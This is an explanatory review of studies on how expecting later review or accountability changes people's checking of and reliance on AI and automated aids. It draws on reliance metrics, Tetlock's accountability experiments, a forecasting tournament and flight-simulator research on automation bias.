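# How expecting later review changes the way people use AI at work

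## What counts as review, and how reliance on AI is measured

People who work with AI usually know that the result will go to someone else, such as a manager reading a report, a judge reading a brief or a colleague checking code. Anticipated review is the expectation, held during the work, that another person will later examine the result or how it was produced. Two literatures bear on whether that expectation changes how people use AI: psychology experiments on people who must justify a judgment, and studies, mostly from human-computer interaction, of when people accept a machine's advice. The two literatures' terms don't match well, so they need careful definition.

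An analyst might use a language model, a program that generates text in reply to instructions, to write a report on one of her firm's suppliers. Her manager will read the report the next day. She is directing the model when she tells it which filings to use, or rejects a draft and narrows the question. She is checking when she compares the output with a source, a test or her own work before using it, for example by opening a filing to see whether it contains the debt figure in the draft. Researchers also call this verification. When she leaves the figure in the report, she is relying on the model, whether or not she checked first.

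These three can vary independently. She might write long, careful instructions because the manager dislikes sloppy prose, but never open a filing. Or she might check everything, find it sound and keep nearly all of it, which is heavy but sensible reliance. So evidence that review changes one of the three doesn't show how it affects the others.

Accountability is the expectation that one may have to explain or justify one's conduct to someone who can reward or punish it. Felt accountability is how far a person believes she will have to answer for her work, whatever the formal rules say. Even if every report must be reviewed, the analyst may feel very little accountability if the manager approved the last twenty without question. Responsibility does not depend on being questioned. The analyst has to get the debt figure right because that is her job, even if nobody ever asks about it. Telling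 people that a decision is theirs is therefore a different treatment from telling them that someone will question them about it. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) found that reminding people of their responsibility did not make them check an AI hiring tool more intensively.

What the manager can see also matters. She may have only the finished report, or she may also have the record of the session, including the instructions, the model's answers and the edits. From the report, she can spot a figure that clashes with what she already knows, but she can't tell whether the analyst looked up a correct figure or pasted it in without checking. The record would show her which happened, though not, by itself, whether the figure is right. This difference is similar to the one between process accountability (having to justify how one reached a decision) and outcome accountability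 (being judged on how the decision turned out), but it is not the same. A manager with only the report can still hold the analyst accountable for the process by asking where a number came from. The report also doesn't show how the decision turned out, and it may take a year to learn whether the supplier fails.

### Putting a number on reliance

Reliance is a behavior, while trust is an attitude. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but follows the advice anyway because it still looks like the best option. A person can also trust an adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation. Self-reports of reliance on an AI are a poor substitute for observing what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), self-reported reliance correlated at only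 .425 with actually following the AI's advice, so it accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in that behavior.

For numerical estimates, the usual measure is weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI estimate − first estimate)

Suppose the analyst thinks that replacing the supplier would take 100 days. The model estimates 140, and she writes 130 in the report. Her weight on advice is (130 − 100) / (140 − 100), or 0.75, which means she moved three quarters of the way toward the model's estimate. A value of 0 would mean that she ignored the estimate, and 1 that she adopted it. The measure is undefined if she and the model agreed from the start, and it doesn't show whether moving was a good idea. If the replacement takes 145 days, she moved too little, but if it takes 105, she would have done better to keep her original estimate.

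For questions with a right answer, Schemmer and colleagues propose two rates for measuring reliance. Both require the person to answer before seeing the AI's answer. They exclude cases where the two answers match, since nobody can tell then whether the person relied on the AI or on herself, and this leaves four possible cases.

| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
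| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct switch |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct resistance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |

The rate of correctly switching to right advice is the number of correct switches divided by all the cases in which the person began wrong and the AI was right. The rate of correctly resisting wrong advice is the number of correct resistances divided by all the cases in which the person began right and the AI was wrong. (The paper's names for them are relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance.)

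Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 online participants, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with advice from a text classifier. The researchers picked the 16 reviews so that the advice was right exactly half the time. Participants who got only the advice switched to it when it was right in 29.59 percent of the relevant cases and resisted it when it was wrong in 71.87 percent. They therefore gave in to wrong advice about 28 percent of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice, which means they were mostly keeping their first answer. This makes it hard to accept the paper's view that the 71.87 percent is a sign that people could tell when the advice was wrong. In the group that also saw which words had driven the classifier's verdict, correct switching rose to 38.87 percent while resistance to wrong advice hardly changed,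 at 69.45 percent, which suggests a slight ability to tell right advice from wrong.

Other experiments also show why both numbers are needed. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced more correct switching than explanations based on features of the case, but less correct resistance than no explanation at all. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding explanations improved overall reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But when the AI was wrong, people overrode it in 40.0 percent of cases without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference well within chance, and the paper found no sign that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. Expecting a review could easily have the opposite effect. If knowing about Friday's review makes the analyst suspicious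 of everything the model writes, she will resist more wrong advice but also refuse more right advice, and a study that counted only the wrong advice she resisted would show only an improvement.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn this into a calculation. They define a person's reliance level as the probability that she chooses the AI's answer when it differs from her own, and then ask how well an ideal decision-maker could do while accepting the AI's answer equally often. In an invented example, the analyst and the model disagree on ten yes-or-no questions. The model is right on six, she is right on four, and the documents contain enough clues to tell which. Using the clues perfectly would give ten right answers, and always following the model would give six. Suppose she accepts the model's answer eight times, including five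 of the six times it is right. She gets six right answers, no more than if she had always followed the model. Accepting the best eight would have given her eight. Of the four right answers she missed, she therefore lost two by accepting too often, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, and two by accepting in the wrong places, which they call discrimination loss. A warning that makes her accept less often might recover the first two, but it won't recover the others unless it also makes her look at the clues.

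Researchers have not settled on one set of measures. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments, of which 13 report overreliance and ten report the rate of correct switching. Researchers also define overreliance differently. If a person begins wrong, gets wrong advice and ends wrong, an older scoring method counts that as overreliance, but Schemmer and colleagues exclude the case because the advice did not turn a right answer into a wrong one. Researchers who study automated aids in cockpits instead divide errors into omission errors (missing a problem that the aid did not flag) and commission errors (following an instruction that other information contradicts).

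### Judging the outcome or the strategy

All of these scores, except weight on advice and Guo and colleagues' reliance level, depend on whether the AI turned out to be right. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this outcome-graded reliance and think it is the wrong standard. Their example is two loan applications with identical details. The AI makes the same prediction for both and the loan officer follows it both times, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Under outcome grading, the officer's reliance counts as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although she could not have told the two applications apart.

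They prefer strategy-graded reliance, which counts following the AI as appropriate when a person should expect it to do better than she would. If she is right 60 percent of the time and the AI is right 99.999 percent of the time, she should defer when unsure, and deferring is still appropriate on the rare occasions when the AI is wrong. A common outcome-graded measure of overreliance is the share of the AI's wrong answers that a person accepts. Someone who always deferred to that AI would score 100 percent.

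The expectation can be based on more than a track record. Fok and Weld give the example of photographers who leave the camera on automatic exposure but override it in snow, where they know it errs. For the analyst, the equivalent might be a model that reads clean tables well and scanned ones badly. Strategy grading requires somebody to know, or guess, how accurate both the person and the AI are on this kind of task. Fok and Weld concede that a person who misjudges her own accuracy can follow the rule and still make the result worse. Experimenters usually have an answer key but lack those estimates, which is a good practical reason why outcome grading dominates. "Overreliance" in its full sense covers both accepting AI output that is wrong and accepting output that one had good reason to doubt.

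A manager faces the same choice on Friday. If she knows by then that the debt figure is wrong, she can grade the outcome in a second. To grade the strategy, she has to reconstruct what the analyst knew on Thursday, and the finished report may not help much with that.

### What a log of the session adds

Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review asked people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. Office workers rarely answer first, so there is usually no initial estimate to use in calculating their reliance on the AI. A ten-page draft also has no single right answer to switch to. Raees and Papangelis list text-generating AI among the areas where the existing measures fit worst.

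Session logs partly avoid this problem. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 77 people three tasks (a ranking quiz, an article summary and a travel plan) to do with a chatbot built on GPT-4. The researchers had planted plausible errors in the chatbot's answers, and they scored overreliance by the extent to which those errors remained in the final work. They also recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and switches to other windows. People who let few errors through tended to read the task carefully at the start and edit what they had pasted. Those who let many through skipped the reading, returned to the chatbot repeatedly and copied whole sections. Some of them hesitated over a false statement, asked the chatbot a follow-up question and then accepted the statement anyway. That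 exchange could look like checking in a log, even though they had consulted only the chatbot.

The patterns are correlations among volunteers recruited through two universities, and logs don't capture what someone already knew or looked up on paper. The researchers had also told participants to take the work seriously or risk a cut in pay, so even this supposedly unreviewed baseline included a threat of evaluation. Still, logged checking seems to be associated with better work. In Kupfer and colleagues' hiring experiment, people who inspected the applicants' data more intensively picked more suitable candidates.

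### When checking is worth the time

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice rather than something people cannot help. In their account, checking AI output takes effort and accepting it takes none, so people check when the benefit seems worth the effort. They observe that people seldom send an automatically suggested reply to an important email from their boss.

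Their evidence comes from five studies in which 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with an AI that was right 80 percent of the time. When the AI only named an exit, people accepted more of its wrong answers in medium mazes than in easy ones. Highlighting the AI's path, so that a wrong answer visibly ran through a wall, reduced overreliance in the largest mazes. It made no difference in the small or medium ones, though the researchers had predicted that it would in the medium ones. Overreliance also fell when a correct answer earned more money. None of the experiments tested the effect of review. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes the bonus as a stand-in for other benefits, such as making a task more satisfying, but applying this to avoiding a manager's displeasure is an extrapolation.

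With that caution, a simple condition illustrates how review could enter the calculation. The analyst gains by checking a figure when

p × d × r × S > c

where p is the chance that the figure is wrong, d the chance that checking would reveal it, r the chance that the manager would catch the error if it stayed in, S the penalty to the analyst if that happened, and c the cost of checking. Say p is 0.05, d is 0.8, checking takes 10 minutes, and being caught would cost her the equivalent of 600 minutes in rework and lost standing. If the manager catches half of all errors, checking saves her 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 600 = 12 minutes on average, and it pays. If the manager catches one error in five, it saves 4.8 minutes and doesn't. The break-even point is a catch rate of about 42 percent.

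These numbers are invented, and no one expects the analyst to do the multiplication, but the condition makes two things easier to see. The r that matters is the one she believes in on Thursday, so a manager who secretly reads every line doesn't affect her until she finds out. The effort of checking and its chance of success also depend heavily on what the model produces. Fok and Weld note that a quoted passage from a trusted source lets a reader confirm a fact at a glance, whereas highlighted words in a film review don't establish whether the reviewer liked the film. The analyst can quickly check a debt figure that comes with a page number, but she may be unable to check a forecast of the supplier's sales by Friday, however hard she tries.

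The condition also ignores how much the analyst cares about the error itself. If a wrong figure would bother her more than losing 130 minutes, whether or not anyone caught it, she will check even under the manager who misses four errors in five. And the condition assumes that people who expect scrutiny look for mistakes, which experiments on accountability have found only in some circumstances. She might instead work out what the manager already believes about the supplier and write that.

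## Experiments on people who expect to justify a judgment

Psychologists have asked since the early 1980s whether people who expect scrutiny look for their own mistakes or say what they think their reviewer wants to hear. Philip Tetlock, then a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, ran many of the early experiments, none of which involved AI. Most laboratory studies of judgment let participants answer in private, and Tetlock objected that people outside the laboratory are nearly always accountable to somebody.

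### Learning about the review before or after the evidence

In a typical experiment, researchers told one group that its answers would be confidential and untraceable. They told another group that someone would later ask them to explain their answers and would tape the conversation. Both groups did the same task before any conversation took place, so any difference between them had to come from expecting it.

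In one of these experiments, published in 1983, participants read the evidence in a murder case. People who read evidence piece by piece tend to give too much weight to what they see first. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, report that participants who expected to justify their judgment did not overweight the early evidence, and that they also remembered the evidence better. But the benefit appeared only when participants knew before reading that they would have to justify their judgment, according to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of Tetlock's early work. Those who found out afterward had already read the evidence in their usual way and could no longer notice what they had skimmed.

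Accountability reduced other errors too. People usually take an essay as a sign of what its writer believes, even when someone else chose the writer's side, but accountable participants took more account of the writer's lack of choice. Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, showed participants a stranger's answers to 16 items from a personality questionnaire and asked them to predict the stranger's other answers. Accountable participants predicted more accurately and were more realistic about how often they would be right. They had also described the strangers in more complex terms, which statistically explained part of the improvement.

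Accountability had different effects from having to present one's work or caring more about it. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989), people who expected only to pass on their views to an uninformed listener took essays at face value even more than usual. Making a task seem more important increased overconfidence, whereas accountability reduced it. So the bonuses in Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze studies may be a poor substitute for a reviewer.

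### Agreeing, criticizing and defending

Other research from the same period suggested that accountability could be harmful. Negotiators who had to justify a deal to the people they represented found it harder to compromise. In a 1979 experiment, decision-makers put the most money into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a skeptical board. Tetlock and his co-authors thought that the findings of harm and the findings of benefit could both be right. They proposed that a person's response to accountability depends on whether she knows what the audience thinks and whether she has already committed to a position.

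Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned 325 people to eight groups and asked for their views on affirmative action quotas, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. Some answered anonymously. The rest knew from the start that they would have to justify their opinions to another participant. The researchers described this person as consistently liberal or consistently conservative, or gave no description. Half of the participants wrote down their thoughts on each issue before marking their position on a scale, and the other half marked their position first.

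Two coders then scored the written thoughts from 1 to 7 for integrative complexity, which measures how many sides of a question a person recognizes and how well she connects them. A participant who only called capital punishment barbaric scored 1. One who thought some crimes deserved it but worried about executing an innocent person scored 3. A score of 5 required some explanation of how the considerations fit together, such as when one outweighs the other.

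| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, position first | Position, thoughts first | Position, position first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

(Positions are on a seven-point scale, where a higher number is more liberal.)

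Participants who knew the audience's views and had not yet marked a position moved toward those views. Compared with the anonymous group, they were about 0.7 points more liberal when the audience was liberal and 0.4 points more conservative when it was conservative. Their reasoning was only slightly more complex than the anonymous group's.

When participants did not know the audience's views, they could not match their answers to them. On average, their positions stayed close to those of the anonymous group rather than moving to the middle of the scale, but their reasoning became more complex as they tried to anticipate objections. Tetlock calls this preemptive self-criticism.

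Accountability had the reverse effect on people who had already marked a position. Their thoughts were simpler than those of anonymous participants who had also marked a position first, and they mostly listed reasons why they were right, a pattern called defensive bolstering. Anonymous participants reasoned about equally well whether they marked a position before or after listing their thoughts, so the simpler thinking came from the combination of committing to a position and expecting a challenge, not from commitment alone.

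The improvement was modest, since the average of 2.05 was still well below the 3 that a participant got for plainly acknowledging two sides. The experiment shows that people reasoned in a more complex way, but it cannot show that they reached better conclusions, because political opinions can't be scored as right or wrong. The order effect is still worth taking seriously for work with a language model, which can produce a complete draft before its user has thought about the question. If the analyst adopts the model's verdict on the supplier before she thinks about Friday's review, she may spend her effort defending the draft, even though she knew about the review all along. This is an extrapolation, because participants in the experiment were defending their own opinions.

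The researchers had expected people to agree with their audience almost automatically, but participants who marked their position before writing anything down hardly moved. People seem to have shifted by imagining how the other person saw the issue. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that some people shift without realizing it, while others do it deliberately and return to their earlier position once the audience has gone. A manager who reads a report that agrees with her can't easily tell whether the analyst was persuaded, was being tactful or had reached the same view independently.

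### Conditions for better judgment

In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed experiments to find out when accountability reduces errors of judgment, when it makes no difference and when it makes them worse. They concluded that accountability is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking when people learn about it before they form an opinion and do not know what the audience thinks. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, cares about how people reached the judgment, and has a legitimate reason to ask.

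When people learn that they must justify a judgment matters because those who have already formed an opinion tend to look for ways to defend it. If they don't know the audience's views, they can't simply agree with them. A knowledgeable audience is harder to satisfy with a plausible story because it may know about evidence the story leaves out. The audience's interest in accuracy matters because people supply what the audience rewards. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of forecasters, who would presumably write jokes if their audience rewarded funny explanations.

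People who expect to explain how they reached a judgment have a reason to examine their own steps, whereas someone who will answer only for the result may get by on luck or habit. Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015) point out in *An accountability account*, their review of workplace research, that people who find the scrutiny excessive or unreasonable may resent it and lose interest in the work, so it matters that they see it as legitimate.

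An ordinary manager meets only some of these conditions. She has a legitimate reason to ask for a justification, and the analyst knows about the review in advance. But after a year of working together, the analyst probably knows what the manager thinks of the supplier. That makes the analyst more like the participants who expected to answer to a liberal or a conservative than those who expected to answer to a stranger. Tetlock told Government Executive that most forms of accountability do not help.

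Accountability also cannot give people knowledge they lack. Hall and colleagues describe a 2002 study in which highly accountable auditors who knew little did worse as their task became more complex. So did auditors who knew a lot but had little accountability.

### When more thought made judgment worse

The experiments in which accountability helped all used tasks where people went wrong by considering too little, for example by overlooking later evidence or a writer's circumstances. Tetlock and Boettger looked for a task in which considering more would do harm, and used the dilution effect, the tendency of irrelevant details to weaken the influence of relevant ones.

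The researchers asked 160 undergraduates to predict the grade average of a student called Robert, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some participants learned only this. Others also read that Robert was cheerful, that he played tennis or racquetball a few times a month, that his friends considered him honest, and that he had never dated anyone for longer than two months. At least 80 percent of people in a pretest had judged each of these details useless for predicting grades. The researchers told participants that the average was about 3.0 and that they should predict this if they had no useful information.

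When participants knew only the study hours, those who were not accountable made predictions 0.58 grade points from the average, and accountable participants made predictions 0.62 points from it. Adding irrelevant details reduced these distances to 0.32 points for people who were not accountable and 0.11 for those who were. The details therefore reduced the influence of study hours by about four fifths for accountable participants and by less than half for the others. The same happened when participants judged how likely a psychotherapy patient was to be a child abuser.

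When the extra details were relevant, such as Robert's enjoyment of his courses, accountable participants made more extreme predictions than the others, which suggests that they weren't just afraid to commit themselves to an extreme answer. Their written comments suggest that they tried to use every detail. One took Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability, which would hurt his grades, and another decided that his tennis showed high energy, which would help them. Tetlock and Boettger argued that accountability made people use more information without making them better at judging whether it was useful.

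This result warrants some caution because each average comes from only 20 people. The participants might also have reasonably assumed that the researcher had a reason for including the facts, although the instructions said that the information might not be useful. Even so, the result is relevant to work with a language model, which can provide pages of fluent background on a supplier in seconds. An analyst who wants to show that she has considered everything could easily give that background too much weight and the debt figure too little. She would then be thinking harder without discriminating any better on the earlier reliance measures.

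Tetlock and Mellers list further harmful effects of accountability in a 2011 chapter for the National Academies. One is that people become more susceptible to reasoning that sounds plausible but is wrong, which could matter when they have to judge well-written AI output. But the same list includes studies in which accountability made people take evidence against their own hypothesis more seriously.

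The direction of the effect can depend on a person's department. Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, had employees of several advertising agencies take part in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. According to Hall and colleagues' summary, accountability led account and research staff to give market research more weight in their predictions, and creative staff to give it less. Brown attributes this to people emphasizing whatever was acceptable to the group they felt answerable to. If that carries over to AI, people who expect review would rely more on a tool their team admires and less on one it distrusts.

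### Process accountability and outcome accountability

The usual advice was long to hold people accountable for how they decide rather than for how the decision turns out. An influential experiment by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) supported it. As *What I do or how I do it* (2021) describes the study, participants chose jurors for a fictional court case. Those who expected to justify their process made more use of the information about potential jurors and were more self-critical. More systematic use of the information was associated with more accurate choices, but only when the information was relevant to the case, which fits the dilution experiment. Being accountable for the outcome was associated with poorer decisions and more stress. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared it to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player, which adds pressure without telling him how to get one.

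In a 2002 experiment by Brtek and Motowidlo, participants watched recorded job interviews and predicted how well the candidates would perform. Those held accountable for how they made their predictions were more accurate, entirely because they paid closer attention.

Later results were more mixed. Hall and colleagues describe a two-stage decision task from 2007 in which outcome accountability improved performance in the first stage and process accountability improved it in the second. They also describe a 2011 study in which process accountability worked better when people could weigh each piece of information separately and add up the results, while outcome accountability worked better when the meaning of one piece depended on the others. This may be because people often recognize such patterns without being able to explain how, so having to explain themselves pushes them toward a method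 that is easier to describe but less suited to the task.

Chang and colleagues ran the largest test from August 2014 to June 2015, as part of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. They randomly assigned 1,850 people to process accountability, outcome accountability or a hybrid of the two. Participants could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a given date, and could update their probabilities until each question closed. All received the same forecasting training.

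People under outcome accountability were judged only on accuracy. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a person gave and what happened (1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others). Someone who gives 75 percent to an event that then happens scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 2.

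In the process accountability condition, half of a person's score came from other forecasters' ratings of her written reasoning. The other half came from behaviors that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often, clicking on news stories and including links in justifications. Participants knew in general how the researchers calculated this half, but not which behaviors counted. In the hybrid condition, accuracy and process counted equally.

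Chang and colleagues averaged the forecasts within each condition and scored the averages. Outcome accountability had the best score at 0.277 (lower is better), followed by the hybrid at 0.297 and process accountability at 0.330. The differences were smaller among individual forecasters. Those under process accountability were slightly less accurate than those under outcome accountability on the Brier score, but not detectably so on a second measure of accuracy. The hybrid group did about as well as the outcome group. The gap between process and outcome accountability appeared only on later questions, so an hour-long experiment would not have detected it.

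The paper also reports that accountable forecasters did much better than a group with no accountability, scoring 0.282 against 0.411. This comparison is weak. According to the paper, the researchers did not assign people to the unaccountable group at random. That group also received no feedback on its process or results, so it had less chance to learn, whatever its members expected.

Process accountability did produce more persuasive explanations. Other forecasters who read the written justifications changed their own forecasts 10.6 percent of the time if the writer was accountable for process and 8.2 percent of the time if the writer was accountable for outcomes. But when readers did change their forecasts, they gained about the same amount of accuracy in both cases. For a manager who judges a report by how well the analyst explains it, this suggests that a convincing explanation is weak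 evidence of a better judgment.

Process accountability did worse on accuracy, even though it rewarded behavior that had predicted accuracy before. Chang and colleagues argue that this is because outcome accountability leaves people free to try new strategies, citing a flight-simulator experiment by Skitka, Tetlock's co-author in 1989, among other evidence. A simpler possible explanation is that the number of links and clicks stops being a sign of diligence once people have a reason to produce them. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only one version of each kind of accountability and that another process score might have done better.

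*What I do or how I do it* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about trying new strategies. It combines two surveys of employees, with 361 and 438 respondents, and a laboratory experiment with 211 participants. Process accountability was associated with more exploration of new ways of working, while outcome accountability was associated with less exploration and more reliance on established methods. The paper's explanation is that a familiar method is a safer way to get an acceptable result and is easier to defend if the result disappoints.

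The two findings may be compatible. Chang's forecasters received accuracy scores about three times a month, so they could experiment, learn from a failure, and lose little by it. An employee whose next result affects her promotion risks more by experimenting. The analyst is in an even worse position because she may wait a year to find out whether the supplier fails, and until then she can't learn much from being held accountable for the outcome.

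Researchers are still working out how much the effects of process and outcome accountability depend on the task. Sluga's *Hour of Judgment* compares the two in experiments on learning to predict from several cues, solving puzzles that require a sudden insight, and adapting a decision strategy to its environment. It also studies how loan officers make lending decisions. Sluga starts from the possibility that the differences between the two kinds of accountability depend on factors researchers don't yet understand well. The evidence doesn't yet support a general rule that reviewers should ask about process and ignore results.

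### Felt accountability in organizations

Participants in these experiments had usually just learned that they would be accountable, and most expected to answer to a stranger. Employees, by contrast, answer to several people they know, and may have done so for years. Hall, Frink and Buckley reviewed 57 empirical articles published since 1998 on accountability in organizations, concentrating on felt accountability.

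In one study in the review, employees whose managers monitored them more closely felt more accountable, both for doing the job and for helping colleagues. In a 1974 experiment, people went to greater lengths to explain their performance to superiors than to peers. In a later experiment, people who rated others' performance were more accurate when they answered to someone of higher status and more generous when they answered to someone of lower status. An analyst might therefore check the same report differently for her manager than for a junior colleague.

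The effects on employees are mixed. Several studies found that people who feel more accountable also feel more tense at work, and one linked accountability to emotional exhaustion, though having more control over one's own work seemed to offset this. Some studies associate accountability with higher job satisfaction and others with lower. Results for voluntary help to colleagues and the organization also vary. One study found less of it among employees who felt more accountable, another found more, and a third found the most among those who felt either very little or very much accountability. Hall and colleagues suggest that some accountability may motivate people while too much strains them, though no one has established how much is too much. They also warn that surveillance systems can be costly and that people may resent feeling overly monitored.

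Part of the difficulty is measurement. The most common questionnaire has eight items, and only one is directly about whether people have to explain what they do. Others are about whether colleagues' jobs depend on the respondent or whether her efforts are important, which is closer to responsibility. Two refer to top management, whom many employees rarely deal with. Most people also say they feel accountable when asked, perhaps because it would look bad to say otherwise. An analyst who expects her manager to question every figure could easily get the same score as one who takes her job seriously but expects no questions.

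## Flight-simulator experiments with an automated aid

Tetlock's participants judged evidence without a machine's help. In the 1990s Linda Skitka, one of his co-authors, began studying automated cockpits with Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center. The aviation industry had added computers that navigate, calculate fuel-efficient routes and detect faults, largely to reduce human error. Skitka and Mosier thought these aids also caused new errors through automation bias, the use of automated cues as a substitute for seeking and weighing information oneself. They wanted to know whether people who expected to answer for their performance would be less prone to it.

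### The simulated flight

The student participants used NASA software that reduces flying an airliner to a few tasks on a screen divided into quarters. In one quarter, they used a joystick to keep a symbol for their aircraft lined up with a moving target. This tracking task never stopped and needed the most attention. Another quarter showed a map with waypoints, drawn as colored triangles, and participants pressed a button as they passed each one, as if radioing their position. A third quarter showed gauges. When a gauge entered its red zone, participants had 10 seconds to press the right button before it returned to normal. In the last quarter, an automated monitoring aid announced these events and told participants what to do.

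*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates each flew eight flights of just over eight minutes. Half of the students had the aid. The flights contained 100 events. The aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction on the other six. The researchers told students who had the aid that it could make both kinds of mistake but that the gauges and the map were always right, so the students could check any instruction by glancing at another part of the screen.

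| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly: correct responses | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce: events missed | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction: instructions followed | 3.92 | (no instructions) |
| All 100: correct responses | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. General inattention can't explain the difference, since the group without the aid flew the same flights. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and 23 percent of them followed all six.

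The aid still helped students overall. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the events it handled correctly and about six fewer on the events it got wrong. At those rates, it would have stopped helping if it had been wrong on about one event in five, assuming students kept using it the same way. The students therefore needed to keep using the aid while also watching the gauges.

The students estimated the aid's reliability at about 82 percent, both for announcing events and for giving the right instruction, when the true figure was 94 percent, so a belief that it was infallible does not explain why they followed it. Those who agreed more strongly that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors, with a correlation of .44 for omission errors and .66 for commission errors. This suggests that accountability might reduce these errors, although students answered the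 question after flying and may only have been describing what they had done.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two reasons why people follow wrong advice from automated systems. They overlook signs of an error, or they think the system's judgment is better than their own. Expecting to be questioned later could plausibly make someone check the gauge, but it is less clear that it would help someone who sees that the gauge contradicts the aid and believes the aid anyway.

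### Answering for accuracy, speed or tracking

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability directly in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), again with students and the simulated flight. They made different groups accountable for their overall performance, the accuracy of their responses, how fast they responded, or how well they tracked the target. One group was not accountable for anything.

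Students who were accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer automation errors, but those accountable for speed or tracking did not. So accountability helped only when students expected questions about something they could improve by checking the aid.

Limited attention probably explains part of this. Tracking could keep a student busy for the whole flight, so a student who expected questions about her tracking had reason to watch the target and leave the gauges to the aid. A student who had to answer for her speed could respond fastest by pressing the button as soon as the aid prompted her. Accountability for the wrong thing might increase reliance on an aid, though the experiment gives stronger evidence that such accountability fails to reduce errors than that it adds to them.

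The analyst is in a similar position if her manager only asks whether the report will be ready by Friday. She has a reason to work quickly, and accepting the model's debt figure is quicker than opening the filing. The manager might do better to ask where the figures came from. The manager may not need to pick out the risky figures in advance, since accountability for overall performance also worked in the simulator. But overall performance was clearly defined there, because each event had a correct response. An analyst who expects her manager to judge the report as a whole may think mostly about how well it reads.

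Accountability was likely to help in the simulated flight for other reasons too. Students knew before they started what they would have to answer for, which is one of the conditions Lerner and Tetlock identified, and they could not satisfy a reviewer by guessing her opinion of a gauge reading. The gauges were always right, so paying more attention to them could only help. In Tetlock and Boettger's grade predictions, by contrast, accountable participants paid more attention to useless facts.

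### Professional pilots

Mosier's group ran a parallel experiment in which commercial pilots flew a simulator with computerized displays like those in modern airliners. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) summarized the student and pilot studies in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*. In both studies, participants who saw themselves as accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check that it was working correctly, and they made fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reported much the same result.

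When the researchers published the experiment with pilots in full in 1998, they reported that the assigned accountability had made no significant difference to the pilots' performance. The benefit appeared only in later analyses, which sorted pilots by whether they said they had felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation. The title of the second paper suggests that making people accountable reduced their errors, but both summaries also compare people by whether they felt accountable, not by the group the researchers had assigned them to.

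That second finding is a correlation, because the researchers could randomly choose which pilots to make accountable but not which would feel accountable. An invented example shows how the two results can occur together. Suppose 12 pilots are told they must justify their decisions and 12 are not. Each group has six careful pilots, who feel accountable whatever they are told and make one error each, and six who feel no accountability and make three errors each. Both groups average two errors, so the instruction has no effect, yet the pilots who feel accountable make a third as many errors as the others.

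The causation could also run the other way. A pilot who has just double-checked everything may readily say that she felt accountable, while one who missed a fault may prefer to say that the flight was only a simulation. The researchers made this comparison after the planned one had found nothing, and searching through data after a null result increases the chance of finding a pattern that is only luck.

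Felt accountability may still matter. The instruction may have failed because it didn't change how accountable pilots felt. Airlines and regulators already hold pilots accountable for their flying, so even the control group may have felt accountable, and the prospect of questions from a researcher may have added little. Or the instruction may have had a modest effect that the experiment was too small to detect. A study could separate these explanations by measuring felt accountability in both assigned groups to test whether the instruction raised it. If felt accountability rose but errors didn't fall, that would be evidence against it as a cause of checking.

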